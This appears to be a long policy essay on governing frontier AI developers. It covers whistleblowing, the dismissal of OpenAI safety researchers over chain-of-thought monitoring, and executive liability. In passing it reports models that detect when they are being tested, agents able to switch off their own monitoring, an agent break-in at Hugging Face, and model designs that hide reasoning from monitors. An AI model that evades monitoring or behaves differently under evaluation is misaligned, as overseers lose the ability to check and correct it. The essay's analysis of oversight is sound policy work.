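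Tom's Hardware emphasised that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The threshold sounds callous, but California uses almost the same figures to define catastrophic risk, as The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* explains. In California, the figures determine which dangers a company must plan for and report on, whereas in the draft they would limit when the government could step in.

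Wiblin's criticism of the procedure is stronger. The Commerce Secretary would have to show how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and the judge would not have to give the Secretary's expertise any special weight. The government would have to prove the whole case again to renew an order. The danger would also have to be "present or impending", and Wiblin isn't sure that a 10% chance of human extinction the following year would qualify. A court might therefore be unable to act if an evaluator found that a model might become uncontrollable but couldn't say how soon.

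Critics and defenders of the draft disagree partly because they compare it with different things. Even a weak federal power to halt training would be new, but the draft would also have overridden most of the main state laws. It also listed the states' power to halt a model over an imminent catastrophe, but that clause wasn't connected to the part that would have taken powers away from the states. Wiblin thinks the drafters meant to connect the two. No state frontier AI law yet gives officials that power, so the states would mainly have lost the chance to create it.

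The fear of a hostile administration is Hume's maxim applied to governments. An official who disliked Anthropic could threaten to halt its training to win political favours, while ignoring a more dangerous competitor. This is a fair argument for making the Secretary prove the case in court.

But Hume's maxim also applies to AI companies. Under the draft, if a reckless developer had friends in the administration, the Commerce Secretary could decline to go to court, and nobody else could ask for an order. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so that friends in Washington would not be enough to protect a reckless company. The attorneys general would have to meet the same standard of proof, so Anthropic would keep its protection against a vindictive official.

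## What staff can say, and what happens to those who say it

An attorney general can only go to court over a danger he has heard about, and the person who tells him will often be an employee. Staff see alerts and failed tests that never appear in public reports, and they hear what their bosses say off the record. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but that he hears the same people "express fear privately", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

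Employees also have power that auditors lack. AI companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers, and one who quits may take years of knowledge to a competitor, whereas a company can replace a departing auditor with a friendlier one. Wiblin thinks companies respond to criticism partly because they fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that someone who thinks an organisation is getting worse can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. Hirschman thought it often strengthens voice, because people who want to stay have a reason to argue, and managers listen more carefully to someone who might still go.

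A resignation restrains a leader when the person leaving is hard to replace, others may follow, and everyone knows the reason for it. But resignations can remove the people most likely to object. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost its loudest critics, and public money covered its losses.

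Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left by May 2024. They included Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control superintelligence. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed the team and said it was spreading the work across the company. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, technology companies often respond to protests this way, by dissolving the team and declaring that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

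Staff objections restrain a leader when he needs the objectors' cooperation, or when people who could punish him might hear. Otherwise he can listen and change nothing. Hirschman took an example from James Thomson, a former White House official who had watched colleagues object to the Vietnam War. They became the government's official doubters. Everyone else could feel they had heard the other side, and the doubters could feel they had done their duty, but nobody had to change the policy. The doubters rarely resigned, because each thought things would be worse without him. A safety researcher who stays at a company she considers reckless may also think things would be worse if she left, and sometimes she will be right.

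Staff loyalty restrains a leader only if staff are loyal to something other than him. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff protected Altman from his own board by threatening to leave unless he returned.

### The agreements that kept former staff quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and people who signed could not mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

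An agreement not to criticize the company silences departing staff when their leaving would make others listen. It also misleads everyone else, who can't tell whether a former employee has no complaints or has signed away the right to voice them.

The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he hadn't known about the clause and should have. Vox then reported that he had signed company documents in April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. His signature doesn't prove that he lied, since chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, but if he didn't read these, that was his own responsibility. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI released most former employees from their promises and said it would remove the terms from its exit papers; Kokotajlo kept his shares.

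In June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed in full. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff discuss risks openly as long as they protect trade secrets. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

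The signatories' last and most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. An employee could wrongly decide that those channels had failed, and publication can't be undone. The signatories partly answered this concern by accepting that staff should first use a proper anonymous channel if one existed.

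In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators later pointed out that OpenAI's code of conduct required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same rules itself.

Companies can also limit what people say without using an exit agreement. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, left later in 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that he left partly because of limits on what he could publish.

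### A letter and a resignation

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times). Signing with so many others is fairly safe, because a company can dismiss one critic far more easily than hundreds of people it worked hard to recruit. For the same reason, a signature is weaker evidence of strong feeling than a resignation.

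Two months later Amodei published his own call to slow down, under nearly the same title, and Altman agreed with it. By then METR had published its report on the Hugging Face attack and Coxon had resigned, so we can't tell how much the letter influenced them. But both men had at least learned from it that many of their employees would support a slowdown.

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of training. He wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views within a day or so. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received his first shares. He told her he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation.

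This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. He still owned shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, but he accused both companies.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. This can be consistent with his post, since someone can think every precaution in a race is genuine and still think the race is reckless. His resignation therefore revealed no hidden misconduct. He offered an insider's judgement and supported it with things he had seen at work, such as models that regularly detect when researchers are testing them.

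Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. So Anthropic's staff could apparently say alarming things without leaving, at least when they revealed no secrets.

Representative Ted Lieu quickly asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to call legislators back to Washington, but Johnson refused to rush, the Los Angeles Times reported. In a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, the California Attorney General has since quoted current and former OpenAI staff warning of the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

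### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute began with a technical question about the reasoning that AI models write out, called a chain of thought. Since late 2024, many models have produced one before they answer, and monitoring software depends on being able to read it. In 2025 Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this "rare glimpse" into how models make decisions. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors.

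By the summer of 2026, people in the industry were discussing designs that would let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to use such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni and some colleagues then wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed the company's secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

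Korbak meanwhile became OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He had argued internally that METR might not get enough access. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, so Korbak was now expected to talk to him too. They used OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Eight days later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published questions to OpenAI about how the technique, "opaque recurrence", would affect oversight. The leak therefore concerned a matter of real public interest, regardless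 of who was responsible for it.

OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

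Each of them gives a different reason. The table combines the Journal's account with their own posts, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He contacted a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it wasn't the only reason |
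| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never leaked secrets | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked to lose that access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They denied being The Information's source and said they had acted within the company's working norms, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. Balesni wrote separately that he thought the company had fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests, according to ABC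 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied the next day that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in the letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, doesn't accuse them of leaking to the press. The company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

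OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, or whether the inquiry found The Information's source. The researchers say they have no written explanation either. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and METR has since hired him.

### Secrecy and fear

OpenAI has good reasons to protect the designs of its models. A competitor could save months of work by learning that a technique works, which can harm safety as well as OpenAI's business. If opaque reasoning makes models stronger, a leaked design could start the race that Pachocki and the researchers both feared.

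OpenAI also has reason to object to disappearing messages. If an employee discusses sensitive work with an outsider and the messages vanish, the company can't check what he said. A company that expects a lawsuit also has to preserve its records. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI hasn't said that this was its concern, and Korbak replies that people throughout Silicon Valley treat disappearing messages as basic security.

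Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed for each person even though all three were dismissed at the same time. This is suspicious but not conclusive, since one investigation could find different faults in three people and lead to their dismissal on the same day. The timing also fits the company's version fairly well, because the researchers had been raising concerns for months and OpenAI dismissed them only after the leak inquiry.

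But the inquiry was always likely to affect people like them most. When a secret about safety gets out, the obvious suspects are employees who talk to outside safety organisations, and most of those employees work on safety. OpenAI could have followed its rules honestly and still removed three of the people who were pressing it hardest.

OpenAI had already dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*, he had upset the company with a memo to directors about its weak security, and the "leak" was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said his concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Two similar cases could mean that OpenAI punishes critics, or that safety researchers are unusually willing to share documents.

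OpenAI usually justifies saying so little on the grounds that employment matters are private. But that privacy mostly protects employees, and these three have publicly asked for an explanation. A full explanation might reveal the secret OpenAI was trying to protect, so the company could instead let an independent lawyer read the evidence and publish only a conclusion. If its case is as strong as it says, it has a lot to gain from this.

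The damage doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. If staff don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong, they may avoid anything that resembles it. Suppose five employees notice a dangerous fault, and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it to an outside assessor. There is a 97% chance that at least one of them reports it. If fear cuts each person's chance to 20%, that figure drops to 67%. If only one employee has noticed the fault, the chance of a report drops from 50% to 20%, so fear reduces it by a larger proportion when fewer people know.

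Nobody has measured whether this happened at OpenAI. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties, but he is not a neutral witness. OpenAI says many of its researchers still work productively with outside organisations. The dismissed researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to turn away assessors, but by mid-November it had signed agreements with METR and three others. Wang expects that employees will be too frightened to tell the assessors what is really going on, and OpenAI can't prevent that just by giving the assessors access.

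### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. The employees who signed the Right to Warn letter complained that these laws were little use to them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. For example, no American law forbids a company from building a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly closes this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also voids contracts that would prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal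 reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their directors about the reports at least every quarter.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so Coxon, who trained models, probably didn't qualify. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to fix the problem, but not reports to journalists or METR. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for the way he talked to METR, as he says, the law may not protect him.

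Balesni's conversations with a board member and an executive come closer to what the law protects. OpenAI could still argue that a worry about the design of future models was too general to count as a specific danger. But in court, the company would have to show more of its evidence than it has shown the public.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by protecting current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For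 Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would also do little to protect someone like Coxon, who thought the whole race was dangerous but could not point to a specific danger that Anthropic had ignored.

Even under a good law, it is hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive a few weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the discrimination. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and the remaining employees will notice this.

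### The warning before Challenger

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, had a channel for his concerns, but it didn't help. The company made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, and he had seen evidence that the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints worked badly in the cold. In July 1985 he wrote to a vice-president that a failure could kill people.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next day's launch of the shuttle Challenger was far colder than for any earlier flight. In a conference call with NASA, Boisjoly and his colleagues argued against launching, and Thiokol's managers at first supported them. They recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the coldest at which a shuttle had flown. NASA officials objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering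 hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Hot gas had leaked past the seals on the coldest flight, but also on a warm one, so the engineers couldn't prove that cold was the cause. Boisjoly told the presidential commission that investigated the accident that this was the wrong test. The engineers had to show that night that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show that a launch was safe.

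Boisjoly warned the right people at his company clearly and in time, but they were free to ignore him. The commission also found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision never learned that Thiokol had first advised against launching. SB 53's reports to directors might have prevented that communication failure, since they take a warning past managers who would like to suppress it, although a quarterly report would be far too slow on the night before a launch. The reports still wouldn't stop directors from ignoring a warning, as Thiokol's managers did.

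OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts deals with both problems better, because the people who want to continue have to prove their case. But the rule only covers alarms about what an agent is doing now. A researcher who thinks next year's model will be impossible to monitor still has to persuade the people who want to build it.

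## Making leaders personally liable in law

None of the Thiokol managers who overruled their engineers went to prison. The company gave up $10 million in fees, so its shareholders paid for the managers' decision. Some people want AI leaders to be personally liable, so that legal penalties fall on them and not only on their companies. Leaders who could lose their savings or their freedom might listen more carefully to an engineer like Boisjoly.

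In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, the investor Giorgos Tsetis (2026) recalls that legal responsibility for his company's hair growth supplements kept him awake at night, and he thinks that was good. It made him worry about dangers that weren't on the safety checklist and want to hear bad news early. He has invested in Anthropic and xAI, so he has some reason not to want their leaders in court, though the penalties he proposes would fall on them, not him.

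### What protects executives now

People are liable for wrongs they commit themselves, even at work, so Tsetis slightly overstates the case in writing that nothing yet holds AI leaders personally accountable. An executive who orders a forgery is liable even if he did it for the company. But he has several kinds of protection when someone three levels below him causes the harm.

Limited liability, the best-known legal protection, means that a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested. It is the least relevant protection here because it doesn't cover managers.

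Under the business judgment rule, when shareholders sue over a bad decision, American courts presume that the directors acted in good faith and on adequate information, and don't second-guess the result. Without this rule, directors might avoid even good gambles. Shareholders want companies to take some gambles because they can own shares in many companies, so one failure won't ruin them. Nobody can diversify against human extinction, so this is a poor reason for leniency about catastrophic risk.

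OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware. In 1985 the state's supreme court found that a company's directors had been grossly negligent in approving its sale after a two-hour meeting. The next year the legislature let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and in 2022 it let companies extend some of that protection to senior officers.

A company can also indemnify an executive who acted in good faith by paying his legal costs and often the damages. Insurance covers much of the rest, though usually not deliberate fraud. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006) found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements with their own money.

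### The duty to find out

Directors have less protection if they never ask what their company is doing. In the 1990s Caremark, a health care company, paid about $250 million after its employees gave doctors illegal payments for referring patients. Shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have noticed. In 1996 the Delaware judge William Allen approved a settlement that gave the shareholders almost nothing, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. Later courts held directors liable only if they made no real attempt to do this, or if they had a system and consciously ignored its warnings.

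Shareholders rarely win these cases, but they do better when the danger is central to the business. Delaware's supreme court let a suit against Blue Bell's directors proceed in 2019, after the company's contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over two 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

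In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, another Delaware judge held that officers have the same duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility, which for a chief executive means the whole company.

OpenAI's board has a safety committee, so a shareholder couldn't easily argue that the directors made no attempt at oversight. The shareholder would have to show that the directors knew of a serious warning and ignored it. That would have been difficult in July 2026, when the warnings apparently hadn't reached the people who needed them. It would be easier after October, when OpenAI announced that its agents could switch off their own monitoring.

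This duty has two large gaps. First, it mostly concerns obeying the law, and until recently hardly any law governed how companies train AI. State laws that require companies to follow their own safety frameworks have therefore strengthened the duty. Second, any damages go to the company, and only shareholders can sue on its behalf. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh profit against a public purpose, but the public can't sue those directors for getting the balance wrong.

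### Rats in the warehouse

American food and drug law goes much further. Joseph Dotterweich was the general manager of a small company in Buffalo that shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his criminal conviction by five votes to four, although there was no evidence that he knew about the shipments, because he shared responsibility for the business that had broken the law. This principle became known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

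John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse and wrote to him in 1970, then found rats in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and again in 1972. Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. He was convicted and fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975. Prosecutors had to prove only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to stop it.

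The doctrine can also lead to prison. A judge sentenced Jack DeCoster and his son Peter to three months each after eggs from their Iowa farms gave thousands of people salmonella in 2010. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

This doctrine is close to the law Tsetis worked under, since food and drug law covers supplements. Applied to AI, it would address the problem of many hands simply, because prosecutors wouldn't have to work out who ignored which alert if the person at the top had the authority to fix the system. But courts have applied the doctrine only to statutes that protect public welfare, such as those on food, drugs and pollution, and a prosecutor first has to show that someone broke such a law. It is also much harder to tell whether a model is safe enough to train than whether a warehouse has rats.

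Executives can already be personally liable for misleading investors about revenue, which Tsetis contrasts with their decisions about safety. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive of a listed American company has had to certify its financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false one carries up to 10 years in prison, and doing so wilfully carries up to 20. Congress could require a similar certification for a company's risk report.

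A signature makes it harder for leaders to claim ignorance, but they can still do so. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive to face charges under the Act, said that five of his former finance chiefs had deceived him. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five had pleaded guilty.

### Britain's senior managers

British politicians were angry that almost no senior banker had been punished after the 2008 financial crisis. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each top manager at a bank has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can punish the manager in charge of that area only if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime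 began.

Regulators have rarely used these powers, with only a handful of public cases after nearly ten years. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000 over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

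It is harder to tell whether conduct improved. When the Bank of England's regulatory arm reviewed the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and there were no similar banks outside the regime to compare them with.

The written statements may be more useful than the fines. If OpenAI had been required to write one, it would have had to decide before July who could restart a test after a security alert, and to name that person. That person would then have had a strong reason to ask what the alerts meant.

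### The bills in Congress

Three bills pending in late 2026 would create penalties for individuals, and they differ most in what a prosecutor would have to prove about the person's state of mind.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to the technology news site MeriTalk, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable for failing to build reasonable safeguards against hacking if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack. It would also make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time".

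A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the training of any model that uses at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for 10 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) specifies that the prison sentences would apply to "certain company decisionmakers" and to people outside companies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, compares the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

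The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is narrower. It would let the Commerce Secretary order a company to stop developing or using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it, whereas under Anthropic's draft the Secretary would first have to persuade a court. Anyone who "willfully violates, or willfully directs, induces, or procures a violation of, an emergency order" could get up to 10 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Civil penalties could reach $10 million per violation for each day it continued.

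| Bill | What a person could be punished for | State of mind | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy | Building an agent that can hack without reasonable safeguards | Knew, or had reason to know, what it could do | Set by the federal hacking statute |
| Sanders–Casar | Breaking the ban or the pause | Reckless | 20 years |
| FRONTIER Act | Defying an emergency order, or getting others to defy it | Wilful | 10 years |

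Suppose a chief executive lets staff test hacking agents without proper monitoring, and the agents shut down a hospital. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalty would not apply unless the Secretary had already ordered the company to stop. The Sanders–Casar bill would apply if the test broke the pause or the ban. The Hawley–Murphy bill fits the case best, because the company plainly knew what its agents could do, but a prosecutor would still have to connect the missing safeguards to the chief executive personally.

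The choice of standard could also affect what leaders say. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means knowing about a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. Prosecutors could quote Amodei's 25% or Altman's warnings to show that they knew of the risk. A leader who had always insisted that AI was harmless would have a better defence, so a recklessness standard gives leaders a reason to keep their fears to themselves. A "had reason to know" standard avoids this because it also covers leaders who should have been worried.

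People also need to be able to tell when they are committing a crime. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The sponsors' summary lends this objection some support, because it defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A crime that carries a 20-year prison term needs a much clearer definition.

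None of these bills is close to becoming law. The Sanders–Casar bill had "long odds" when it was introduced in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and it was still in committee in November. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that bill as pending in a House committee too. Any bill that doesn't pass by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which improves the chances of a reintroduced bill. But President Trump, who called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", could veto it.

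A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would instead limit developers' liability. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for critical harms only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly, so victims of ordinary carelessness would get no compensation from the developer.

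### Lawsuits that name a chief executive

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. Their complaint alleges that Altman personally brought forward the release of the GPT-4o model to beat Google, cutting months of planned safety testing to about a week. If they can prove this, they avoid the usual difficulty of connecting a chief executive to his staff's actions. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Seven more suits filed the same month also named Altman, and none of these cases had reached a jury by the end of 2025.

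Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued Altman personally as well as OpenAI. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that Uthmeier wants a temporary injunction. Among other things, the injunction would stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable. Florida was still asking for it in early November. The claim about advertising may be the most dangerous for Altman, because courts can hold executives liable for deceptive marketing that they took part in or knowingly controlled, and he is the company's most prominent salesman.

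Prosecutors would struggle to charge anyone with hacking over the Hugging Face break-in. The main federal statute requires intentional access without permission, which Dickinson Wright notes is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. But a company can't blame the agent, since the law treats software as a tool of whoever uses it.

Only Musk's suit has produced a verdict, and that verdict was based on a missed deadline. Nobody yet knows, therefore, how an American court would treat an AI leader's personal responsibility for a dangerous system.

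### Why the threat of punishment fails for the largest harms

A penalty deters a rational person only if its size, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, exceeds what they gain by taking the risk. Parking fines meet this condition reasonably well.

Suppose an AI company can make an extra $500 million by skipping a safety test, and skipping it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the company ought to run the test. But if the company is worth $300 billion, it can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is then only $300 million, which is less than it gains, so it skips the test.

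People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful. Many also won't buy enough insurance, since it would mostly protect other people. The economist and lawyer Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper.

Making the chief executive liable as well hardly changes the calculation. If he has $2 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it all in the same accident is an expected loss of $2 million. If he faces 20 years in prison, the same chance is an expected sentence of about a week. He would surely mind prison more than this suggests, but people also tend to believe that something with a 1 in 1,000 chance won't happen to them.

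If an AI accident kills everyone, no court will be left to punish the leader responsible. He would die too, which is a worse punishment than any in the bills, but that prospect hasn't stopped anyone from building AI. A leader may accept the risk to his own life because he expects success to bring so much money, fame or good, but everyone else would bear the same risk for a much smaller reward.

Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules work better than lawsuits when the harm could exceed what the person responsible can pay. In the example, if inspectors catch half of all skipped tests, a fine of just over $1 billion is enough to make skipping unprofitable. If the company pays only after a disaster, the fine would have to exceed $500 billion, which is more than the company is worth. Similarly, the criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on ordinary crime found that the certainty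 of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence.

### Punishing near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that when an AI system does limited damage in a way that could have been catastrophic, courts should add punitive damages for the larger disaster the developer risked.

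For example, suppose a decision carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage, and a 1 in 100 million chance of killing everyone. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, as American regulators roughly do, extinction would cost $80,000 trillion, so the expected cost of that risk is $800 million. No one could sue after extinction, so the developer has to pay for the risk through punitive damages when the smaller accident happens. Since that accident happens only 1% of the time, the punitive damages must be 100 times $800 million, or $80 billion.

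That award is 800 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the actual harm will rarely be constitutional, so it would probably not survive an appeal. Juries would also need to estimate the chance of extinction, on which even AI leaders disagree widely. If it were 1 in a million, the award would be $8 trillion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. Weil therefore also wants developers to carry insurance. Insurers would have their own money at stake and could refuse to cover a reckless training run before it began.

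His proposal targets companies, but criminal law already punishes individuals for creating risks, even when nobody is harmed. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed a crime. Many American states have an offence of reckless endangerment, which covers someone who fires a gun into a crowd and misses. A version for AI could apply to a leader who knowingly ran dangerous agents without monitoring, whether or not the agents broke into anything.

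Britain has had a similar law for banks since 2016. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can get up to seven years in prison, though no one has been prosecuted. But the law leaves out the essential part, which is liability for the risk itself. A manager who takes the same risk commits no offence if the bank survives.

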